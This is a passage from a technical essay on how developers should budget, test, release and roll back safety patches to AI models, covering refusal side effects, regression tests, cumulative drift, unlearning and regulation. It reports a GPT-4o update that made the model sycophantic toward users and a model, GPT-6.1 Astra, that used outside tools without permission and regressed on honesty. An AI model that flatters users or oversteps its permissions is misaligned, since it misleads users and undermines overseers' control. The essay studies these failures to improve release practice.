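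*SafeStart* (2026), which studies how a cheaper way of running some models affects their refusals, uses another tolerance. It treats a change in the share of harmful answers as equivalent to zero if the change's 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 3 percentage points of zero. In the invented service, a 3-point increase would mean three more harmful answers a day among the 100 target requests. If a developer applied the same tolerance to refusals across all traffic, it would allow 300,000 more refusals a day.

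The limits for Anthropic's filters were meant to avoid frustrating legitimate users. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude traffic, and Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rates impractically high. The often-quoted figure of 0.38 percentage points is the rise in refusals measured for a later version on 5,000 conversations, not a limit. That version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%.

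The 0.38-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate is 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic described it as not statistically significant, but the published error bars cover each refusal rate separately. The filters can only block replies, so if both rates come from the same conversations and replies, the filters added 19 refusals and removed none, which chance is very unlikely to explain. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the same rise would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day.

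The paper presented this rise as compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that the 0.38% had limited the system's viability. They reported that its successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month. Comparing the two figures suggests a fall of 87%, but the 2025 system covered only chemical weapons and the tests used different traffic. The paper's own comparison gives a smaller improvement:

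| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attacks | Computing cost relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100% |
| One filter that reads requests and replies together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two-stage filter | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 28% |
| Final production system | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused more than the two-stage filter did, but it had fewer vulnerabilities and a much lower cost. At 10 million requests a day, the difference of 0.014 percentage points is 1,400 refusals a day. Protection against biological and chemical weapons may well justify those refusals, but the paper doesn't put a value on the protection or the refusals. The researchers also didn't use the harm that the filters would prevent to choose their setting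 of 0.1% on WildChat for most of these filters.

None of these numbers is a good default for a safety patch. The researchers chose them to compare methods or to keep a product usable, and only usability has much to do with users.

### A template budget

The 2,000 extra refusals a day that the hypothetical patch may cause have to cover every kind of side effect. Suppose the developer reserves 600 for harmless requests that resemble the target and 1,000 for general traffic. The remaining 400 are for other safety behaviour. With each harmful answer counted as 100 refusals, they allow four more harmful answers a day outside the target. If the service receives 1,000 other harmful requests a day, the share that get a harmful answer would rise by 0.4 percentage points.

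For an urgent fix, the developer could raise the limit on side effects for two weeks to 4,000, the whole estimated benefit. The increase would apply only to the two lines for harmless requests.

| Line | What counts | Test prompts | Normal limit | Two-week limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General traffic | Rise in refusals of harmless requests | A random sample of real requests | 0.01 points | 0.024 points |
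| Benign neighbours | Rise in refusals of harmless requests | Questions about tools, noise and firearms that played no part in making the patch | 3 points | 6 points |
| Critical tasks | Any confirmed refusal or dangerous error that the old model did not make | 300 questions on first aid, poisoning and gun safety | None | None |
| Other safety behaviour | Rise in harmful answers outside the target | Harmful requests on other subjects | 0.4 points, and none on weapons of mass destruction | The same |

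The upper confidence bound on each measured change has to stay below its percentage-point limit. Showing this for general traffic takes about 30,000 prompts if the patched model newly refuses none of them, and more if it newly refuses some. The limit for neighbouring requests also needs a cap for each large group, perhaps 5 points, so that the allowed new refusals don't all fall on one group, such as gunsmiths. If a patch makes answers worse without causing refusals, newly wrong answers need a similar calculation. The budget should also state the patch's minimum success rate on rephrased versions of the pistol request.

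The invented patch exceeds the normal limits for both neighbours and general traffic. Its measured rises of 5 points and 0.02 points are within the two-week limits. However, showing with confidence that a true rise of 0.02 points is below 0.024 points would take more than 300,000 prompts. If the developer can't run that many, it could apply the patch only to requests that mention weapons or noise. That could remove most of the 2,000 refusals elsewhere, and a much smaller test would then be enough.

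## Regression tests, staged release and rollback

A limit on side effects is of little use unless exceeding it stops the release. The developer of the pistol patch therefore has to test the patched model against each limit before release and keep measuring side effects afterwards, because some will appear only in real conversations.

### Building the test suite

A regression test is a fixed check, rerun after every change, that what worked before still works. Software teams usually add one for each bug they fix. After the pistol patch, the developer should add the pistol request and its rewordings, to catch the fault if a later update brings it back. The developer should also add the lawnmower question, to catch any later fix that blocks it. As with a retain set, these prompts must stay out of the training data.

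OpenAI similarly turned observed failures into adversarial tests after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also argues that tests should resemble real use in length, since a model working through many steps can fail in ways that a single question won't reveal. But past failures include only the faults that somebody noticed, so the test suite should also include requests similar to those that caused failures and a sample of ordinary traffic.

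A blocking check stops the release if the patched model fails it. An advisory check gives people information to weigh. For the pistol patch, the developer might divide them like this:

| Check | Type | If the patched model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The limits in the change budget | Blocking | The developer reworks the patch |
| Faults fixed by earlier patches | Blocking | The developer reworks the patch |
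| A search for unexpected differences from the old model | Advisory | The developer writes a test for each alarming difference |
| The impressions of people who have tried the patched model | Advisory | The developer writes a test for what they noticed |

A check that can block a release needs a measure people trust, and many kinds of behaviour don't have one yet. Advisory checks cover those behaviours, but a team in a hurry can easily ignore them. Requiring a new test for each serious warning makes that harder.

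### When the same test can pass and fail

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argues that language models can't be tested like ordinary programs, which usually give the same output for the same input and so need only one run of each test. The paper concerns software that relies on another company's model, which may change without notice. In its case study, on detecting toxic text, updates could make results worse and change which prompt a company should use. The paper argues that testing has to allow for different ideas of what counts as correct, results that depend on small details of the prompt, and replies that vary from run to run.

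Test results vary between identical runs, so a rule that no test may newly fail is unworkable. At the 1.31% rate that Kübler and colleagues measured, about 13 results in a suite of 1,000 tests would change without any patch.

Running each test only once also misses occasional failures. Suppose the patched model refuses a question about an overdose 5% of the time. A single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have a 60% chance. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. For 300 critical questions, that comes to 17,700 replies, which an automated judge can label at modest cost.

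With that many runs, the patched model will produce some failures that the old model also produces occasionally. If each reply had a one-in-1,000 chance of being a refusal both before and after the patch, 17,700 replies would contain about 18 refusals. The developer should therefore rerun each failed question several hundred times on both models and have a person read the failures. The patch has caused the problem only if the patched model fails more often.

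### Trying the patch on real traffic

Checking the two-week limit for general traffic would take more than 300,000 prompts. That is a lot to assemble by hand, but the hypothetical service receives about 400,000 requests an hour, which a shadow test can use. In a shadow test, the old model answers users as usual while the patched model answers copies of their requests. Users never see the patched model's replies, and each request allows a direct comparison of the two models.

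A shadow test, which runs both models on the same requests, needs far fewer requests than a trial that splits users between the patched model and the old one. Suppose the old model refuses 1% of ordinary requests, the patch raises this by 0.02 percentage points, and run-to-run noise changes the outcome for another 0.1% of requests. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the shadow test needs about 190,000 requests. The trial needs about 1.5 million in the patched group, because the two groups send different requests. If that group received 1% of the service's traffic, the trial would take 15 days.

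But a shadow test can't show how people react to the patched model, for example whether they rephrase a refused question or give up. Developers learn this from a staged release, in which they give the new version to a small share of users and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. The delay usually does little harm when the change is a new feature, but a delayed safety patch leaves everyone outside the trial with a model that has a known fault. In the invented service, a patch on 1% of traffic prevents one harmful answer every two days, while a patch on all traffic prevents 50 a day.

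Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the patch is to perform much worse than it did in tests. If one harmful answer counts as 100 refusals and the patch performs as tested, its net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 2,000 refusals a day. Limiting it to 10% of traffic for a day gives up 1,800 of that. If the patch instead causes ten times as many refusals as the tests suggested, or 30,000 a day, its net harm is equivalent to 25,000 refusals a day, and the trial avoids 22,500 of them on the first day. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of so bad a patch is above about 7%. After a large shadow test the chance should be much lower, so a trial of a few hours may be enough.

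People looking for the harmful answer can also exploit a slow release. When 90% of accounts have the patch, someone who opens seven new accounts still has a better than even chance of getting at least one without it.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget to decide when to stop releasing changes. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.999% of its queries successfully each quarter. The other 0.001% is its error budget, so a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses up a fifth of it. The team may keep releasing new features until the budget runs out, then must stop until the service is reliable again. Because everyone accepts this rule in advance, the people who want a release and the people who want stability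 don't have to argue each time.

For the pistol patch, the normal limit of 2,000 extra refusals a day gives a budget of 60,000 over 30 days. If monitoring finds 3,000 a day, the budget will last 20 days, which may be long enough to prepare a narrower patch. If it finds 30,000 a day, the budget will last two days, and somebody should act at once.

Side effects are harder to count than failed queries because a server can record most failed queries automatically but logs a needless refusal as a successful reply. The developer has to judge a sample of refusals and find out whether the old model would have answered. Rerunning the sampled requests on the old model, without showing anyone its replies, makes this possible, and no users have to stay on the unpatched model. The budget should not cover banned losses.

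Stopping releases helps a service that is failing because of recent changes, but it would leave a dangerous fault in place if it also blocked the patch. The sample policy in Google's later workbook on the subject exempts security fixes, and a developer of AI models should likewise exempt urgent safety patches.

Rolling back a patch brings the unsafe answers back, so the level of side effects that triggers a rollback should be higher than the limit for release. In the invented case, the cautious estimate was that the patch's whole benefit equalled the harm from 4,000 refusals a day. If the patch turns out to cause 3,000, leaving it in place while narrowing it is better than withdrawing it. If it causes more than 4,000, or a banned loss, the developer should withdraw it and use a temporary measure, such as a filter for the known wordings of the pistol request.

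### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described the model as supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI published a short account on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to the model's memory of users, and fresher data. For example, training now rewarded replies partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it adds that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding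 sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account measures how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally had good results, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track overall progress. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

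The user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn. A flattering model should do well on these ratings, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same mistaken result with greater confidence. A trial needs at least one measure that the training did not reward.

OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company had expected. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces an April 29 post in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users already had the old version back and paid users were still waiting. About five days passed from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, at a time when 500 million people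 used ChatGPT each week. Most of that time passed before OpenAI decided to act, so a test that caught the problem before release would have helped more than a faster rollback.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

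It is harder to decide when to block a release based on testers' judgement than based on a number. Few releases would go out if any tester's unease could stop one, but testers have little reason to report their unease if it never does. OpenAI could instead have responded to the testers' remarks about GPT-4o with a quick test, describing a few hundred bad plans to the old and new models and counting how often each approved.

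### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed on honesty and on asking permission. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. It also sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

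Useful persistence may be hard to separate from overstepping limits. A model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles will be limits it should have respected. A single score for completed tasks would count both kinds of behaviour as progress.

In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but in 2026 a poor result on deception helped to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to do this after the GPT-4o episode, although the promise may not have been the reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, a stage separate from public release.

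Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. At the least, a developer could publish its threshold. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" narrowly missed a strict standard or clearly failed a loose one.

Both cases involved broad updates that made many changes at once, with no single target. A safety patch is easier to test because its developer can list the behaviours it is meant to change, but it is harder to roll back because doing so restores the fault it was meant to fix. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it lost some intended improvements but did not bring back any fault that the update had been designed to fix. Both cases are still relevant to patches because each model had improved on some measures while its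 conduct got worse. OpenAI caught the second model's problem before release because it had tests for that conduct and acted on the results.

### Keeping the old model as a fallback

A developer can also keep the old model running and use its answers for some requests. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) proposes this for classifiers. In the simplest version, both models classify each input, and the system uses the new model's answer only if that model is more confident. If the old model labels an input "abusive" with 90% confidence and the new one labels it "harmless" with 70%, the system returns "abusive".

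One way to limit regressions is to run the old and new models together and use whichever answer has the higher confidence. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the updated system gets wrong. This method can't cause more of them than the new model alone, because the only other answer it can give is the old model's. Adam and colleagues also prove that it is at least as accurate as the new model if confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Real models aren't perfectly calibrated, and an old model that is more confident in its wrong answer will override the new model's correction.

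Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could show which of a language model's answers an update had broken. They compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. One signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Another, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's reply is under the new model than under the old one. The table gives scores for two sets of programming problems. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the signal ranks every broken answer above all the others.

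| Update | HumanEval, confidence | HumanEval, drift | MBPP, confidence | MBPP, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Neither signal is reliably better, even on the same kind of task. Combining several signals that compare the two versions rarely improved on the best single signal.

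Confidence scored much higher on multiple-choice questions when Sheng and Lu considered only those the old model had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, it scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on those questions and between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions, probably because low confidence identifies hard questions, many of which the old model also got wrong. In practice, a developer doesn't know which answers the old model got right, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

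Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Choosing requests at random would recover about 10% of the broken answers. On school mathematics, after the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, choosing by confidence recovered 40.0%, and choosing by a signal comparing the two versions recovered 26.7%. On MBPP, after the Llama update, the comparison signal did better, recovering 30.8% against 15.4% for confidence.

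Recovering broken answers doesn't guarantee a better overall result, because the old model also replaces some answers that the new one had corrected. Of the three cases that Sheng and Lu discuss in detail, only the Gemma update on HumanEval showed a clear net gain from using the old model's answers. The gain was 1.8 points, or three of the 164 problems. The figures imply that the old model restored five of 17 broken answers and undid two corrections. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, and they present the method as a proof of concept.

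A safety patch raises a more serious problem, because the old model's answer to the target is the fault the patch was meant to fix. A good patch changes the model's behaviour most on the target, so a signal based on disagreement between the two models would tend to send the pistol request back to the old one. A confidence signal could also do this. If the old model's confidence in its helpful opening is 95% and the patched model's confidence in its refusal is 80%, the rule for classifiers would choose the old model. Target requests make up 100 of the invented service's 10 million requests a day, so a 10% fallback could include all of them, and harmful answers could rise from 10 a day back to 60.

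Fallback to the old model is most useful for subjects far from the target, such as school mathematics, where the patched model may have lost some ability and the old model has no known safety fault. It is less useful for benign requests that resemble the target, which the patch is most likely to break. If the developer excluded everything resembling the target from fallback, these requests would be excluded too. If a router could reliably tell the lawnmower question from the pistol request, the developer could use it to decide where to apply the patch in the first place.

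For requests similar to those the patch targets, the developer could let the old model write a reply and have a filter check it before the user sees it. Instructions for silencing a pistol may be easier to recognise in a reply than in a cleverly worded request. But if the filter is reliable enough to make this safe, the developer may not need the patched model.

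## When many small patches add up

A developer who patches a model once a month changes it twelve times a year. Even if each patch stays within its limit relative to the previous version, the model can end up behaving very differently from the version the developer last evaluated in full.

### The arithmetic of small changes

If the original model *M*₀ and the latest version *M*₁₂ give different answers to a question, at least one of the twelve patches must have changed the answer. Therefore

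$$\text{churn}(M_0,M_{12})\le\sum_{i=1}^{12}\text{churn}(M_{i-1},M_i)$$

The total churn from a series of patches, meaning the share of answers that change, can't exceed the sum of the churn from each patch. This rule is called the triangle inequality. Twelve patches with a churn of at most 0.5% each can therefore change up to 6% of answers, but the total would be at most 0.5% if every patch changed the answers to the same few questions.

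The same rule applies to total variation, and to the negative flip rate when it is a share of all inputs. Changes in the refusal rate simply add up. In the invented service with 10 million requests a day, twelve patches that each raise the refusal rate on general traffic by 0.01 percentage points together add 12,000 refusals a day.

Adding up the KL divergences of individual patches does not give an upper limit on the overall KL divergence. Suppose a model opens its answer to the lawnmower question helpfully 60% of the time, and each of twelve patches lowers this by one percentage point, to a final 48%. Total variation is 0.01 for each patch and 0.12 overall. The twelve KL divergences add up to 0.0024 nats, but the divergence between the first and last models is 0.029, about twelve times as much. The ratio can be larger in other cases, so no fixed multiple of the sum is a safe upper limit.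 A developer who has only KL figures can use Pinsker's inequality, total variation ≤ √(KL/2), to convert each one into an upper limit on total variation, then add up the results. In this example, they add up to about 0.12.

The triangle inequality applies only if the developer tests each patch on the version of the model it will change. If the developer instead tests twelve patches separately on the original model and then combines them, the individual results put no limit on the total change.

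### What a comparison with the last version misses

Drug trials have a similar problem, which statisticians call biocreep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that barely works.

The effect of one small patch is also harder to detect than the combined effect of many. Suppose each patch adds 0.005 percentage points to the refusal rate, and run-to-run noise changes the outcome for 0.1% of requests. For an 80% chance of detecting one patch's effect, the developer needs about 2.6 million requests. After twelve patches the refusal rate has risen by 0.06 percentage points, and the developer needs only about 27,000 requests to detect the rise by comparing the patched model with the original.

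Greedy decoding can also make one patch look responsible for a gradual change. In the lawnmower example, each of the first eleven patches lowers the probability of the helpful opening by the same amount, but the answer becomes a refusal only when the eleventh takes that probability below 50%.

### Thousands of knowledge edits

The combined effect of many patches is easiest to study in knowledge edits, because researchers can make thousands of them with little effort. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews early studies in which repeated edits lowered scores on ordinary language tasks and raised perplexity. Some models forgot gradually and others collapsed.

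Newer methods last longer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, estimate how strongly each weight affects the unedited model's predictions, then penalise changes to the sensitive weights more heavily. They made about 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, with these results:

| Method | Edits that succeeded | Success on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
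| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% | 88.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 87.7% |
| MEMIT | 48.0% | 47.6% | 52.5% | 49.4% |
| ROME | 33.8% | 36.5% | 68.2% | 46.2% |

ROME scores fairly well on neighbouring facts mainly because most of its edits failed. With FisherEdit, perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. This 2.6% increase is a small loss, but FisherEdit applies its penalty to each batch's update separately, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

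The theory behind FisherEdit also explains why KL figures don't add up. For a small weight update *u*, the KL divergence is about ½*u*ᵀ*Fu*, where *F* measures the sensitivity of the predictions. For two updates in a row, *u* and *w*, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u+w)^{\top}F(u+w)=\tfrac{1}{2}u^{\top}Fu+\tfrac{1}{2}w^{\top}Fw+u^{\top}Fw$$

The last term is positive if both updates push the predictions the same way and negative if they partly cancel. Two identical updates produce four times the divergence of one.

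Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000 edits. When the researchers instead solved for all 10,000 edits together, starting from the original weights, the model still worked. They then derived a way to add edits one by one and reach the same weights as the joint solution. After each edit, this method finds the total change from the original weights that minimises MEMIT's objective for all the edits so far, so the penalty for disturbing other knowledge applies to the accumulated change instead of the latest step.

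Liu and colleagues also prove worst-case limits on how fast the weights can grow. Growth is proportional to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, logarithmic in that number for methods that protect them, and below a fixed ceiling for the joint solution. The proofs assume that the keys and the required corrections stay bounded. The exact match with the joint solution can fail when an edit to one layer changes the inputs of the next.

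On Qwen3 8B, 98.8% of edits succeeded after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the score for keeping the original output on unrelated prompts was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The edits may not have caused all of that shortfall, since even an unedited model can score low on strict measures of this kind.

Old fixes can also disappear. *HiEdit* (2026) describes cases, after up to 20,000 edits, in which other methods produced garbled output or lost edits, especially the earliest ones. Developers therefore have good reason to keep rerunning regression tests for faults they fixed long ago.

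### A handful of unlearning requests

A safety team is unlikely to release 10,000 patches, but unlearning can do serious damage after only two or three rounds. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten invented authors, two at a time. The model's utility, a combined score for knowledge it should have kept, started at 0.599. The table shows its utility after each request.

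| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 0.562 | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Training to refuse, with COP | 0.499 | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0.470 | 0.465 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| NPO, with COP | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.546 | 0.532 |

NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and COP is the researchers' addition. Of these methods, training to refuse is the closest to a typical safety patch. With it, the model lost 6% of its utility at the first request and 93% by the third. A developer who would accept at most a 10% loss and tested only the first request would have approved the model trained to refuse and rejected the version with COP, which lost 17% at first but stayed usable.

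These results come from one run per method on a small model, and the utility score is a harmonic mean, which falls close to zero if any one of its parts does. But *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. One setting scored higher than another on retained knowledge after the first of four requests (0.473 against 0.423) but lower after the last (0.061 against 0.410).

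Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, offer a partial explanation. Removing one subject can partly erase a related subject that the developer has yet to remove. Unlearning the related subject at full strength later then goes too far and damages other knowledge. At equal levels of forgetting, handling requests in sequence reduced utility more than applying each request separately to the original model or handling all of them at once.

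Their own method, ALKN, applies unlearning less strongly to material the model has already partly forgotten. After five unlearning requests, one small model's utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN and to 0.184 with a common method. In Belieni and colleagues' tests on a different model, however, utility fell to 0.004 with ALKN. A developer therefore can't rely on published stability results and has to test a series of patches on its own model.

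COP records which directions in each layer's inputs the earlier forget sets used, and removes those directions from later updates. This leaves fewer directions for new fixes. At the setting in the table, each request can use up to 256 directions, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could run out after eight requests.

### Several steering vectors at once

Steering vectors don't change a model's weights, but they can interfere with each other. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for different tones by adding them in Llama 3.2 3B. They used a score, based on a judge's ten-point scale, that is positive only if every intended tone becomes stronger. The score fell from 2.52 with one vector to 0.44 with two and −0.13 with three.

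The vectors for "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.45. If the two vectors have equal length, adding them leaves each tone with 55% of its intended strength. Other pairs overlap, so adding them makes the effect too strong. Ghasemi and colleagues combined the vectors into a single rotation of the activations, which did better but still scored only 0.02 with three tones. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) summarises earlier findings that vectors combine better when applied in separate layers, and that success depends heavily on which layers and strengths are used.

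These experiments concern tone and personality, but the same geometry applies to safety patches. Two refusal vectors that each pass their tests alone could, when combined, block far more harmless requests than either does alone, or weaken each other's fix. The developer therefore has to test the combination that users will get.

### Keeping the total under control

The most direct remedy is to keep a fixed reference version, ideally the last one that went through a full evaluation. The developer compares each patched model with its predecessor to see what the patch changed, and with the reference to see how far the model has moved overall. The second comparison should exclude the behaviours that patches since the reference were meant to change, or successful fixes will count as drift.

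Measuring the total churn directly is better than adding up the churn measured for each patch, because each measurement includes noise. Kübler and colleagues found 1.31% churn between identical runs. At that rate, twelve comparisons would add up to about 16% even if no patch had changed anything.

A cumulative limit then caps the share of answers that may differ from the reference, for instance at 2%. Even if each patch was worthwhile, and so the total was too, the result can still be unfair to the people affected. If six of the twelve patches concern weapons, the same gunsmiths get most of the refusals, so large groups need cumulative limits of their own.

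As with an error budget, reaching the limit should trigger a full evaluation and a plan to reduce the accumulated change, but it shouldn't block an urgent fix.

Earlier fixes need a limit as well. Belieni and colleagues state one as

$$|L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i)|\le\varepsilon_i\quad\text{for every earlier request } i$$

where *L_i* is the forget loss for request *i*, *θ_i* the weights just after that request and *θ* the current weights. The limit works in both directions, so later patches may neither undo a fix nor push it much further than the developer intended.

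In periodic retraining, the developer removes the stack of patches by returning to the reference weights, training all the fixes together and releasing the result as one version. The experiments with joint edits and joint unlearning support this approach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, also suggests processing the whole accumulated set of requests each time, because each request often reduces the model's utility by more than 3%. If each reduced it by exactly 3%, the model would retain 54% of its utility after twenty requests.

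*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests waiting until several requests have built up before acting on them. Waiting suits requests to delete data better than it suits dangerous faults. A developer should patch a dangerous fault at once, then merge that patch into the next retraining. The merged version needs a full evaluation, since any retrained patch must be tested again.

### When a patched model counts as a new one

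The last full evaluation probably no longer describes the model once the model exceeds its cumulative limit, or once a patch alters an ability on which the safety case depends. The model's name and the size of the patch are poor guides to whether the evaluation still applies. OpenAI released five major updates under the name GPT-4o, and a prefix of only 50 virtual tokens lowered one model's score on world religions by 11 points. A fixed date for re-evaluation would help to catch changes that the routine tests miss.

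US medical device regulators can approve a range of changes in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. This assessment is the part of the procedure most worth copying for safety patches.

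The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. The definition refers to a single change and gives no rule for adding up small ones.

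These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have had separate duties, such as keeping technical documentation up to date. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a patch does not legally create a new model.

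The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model undermines that case, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change. They also agree to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

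| Rule | What calls for a new assessment | Does it apply to a general chat model? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the approved plan | No, unless the maker offers it as a medical device |
| EU "substantial modification" | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Only as part of a high-risk system, once the duties apply |
| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Yes, for the most capable models of companies that signed |

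The six-month update comes closest to a check on accumulated change. But the code's safety chapter concerns severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. If the model refused 12,000 more questions a day about lawnmowers and similar topics, that would not trigger it, so a developer who wants to limit such refusals must set its own cumulative limit.
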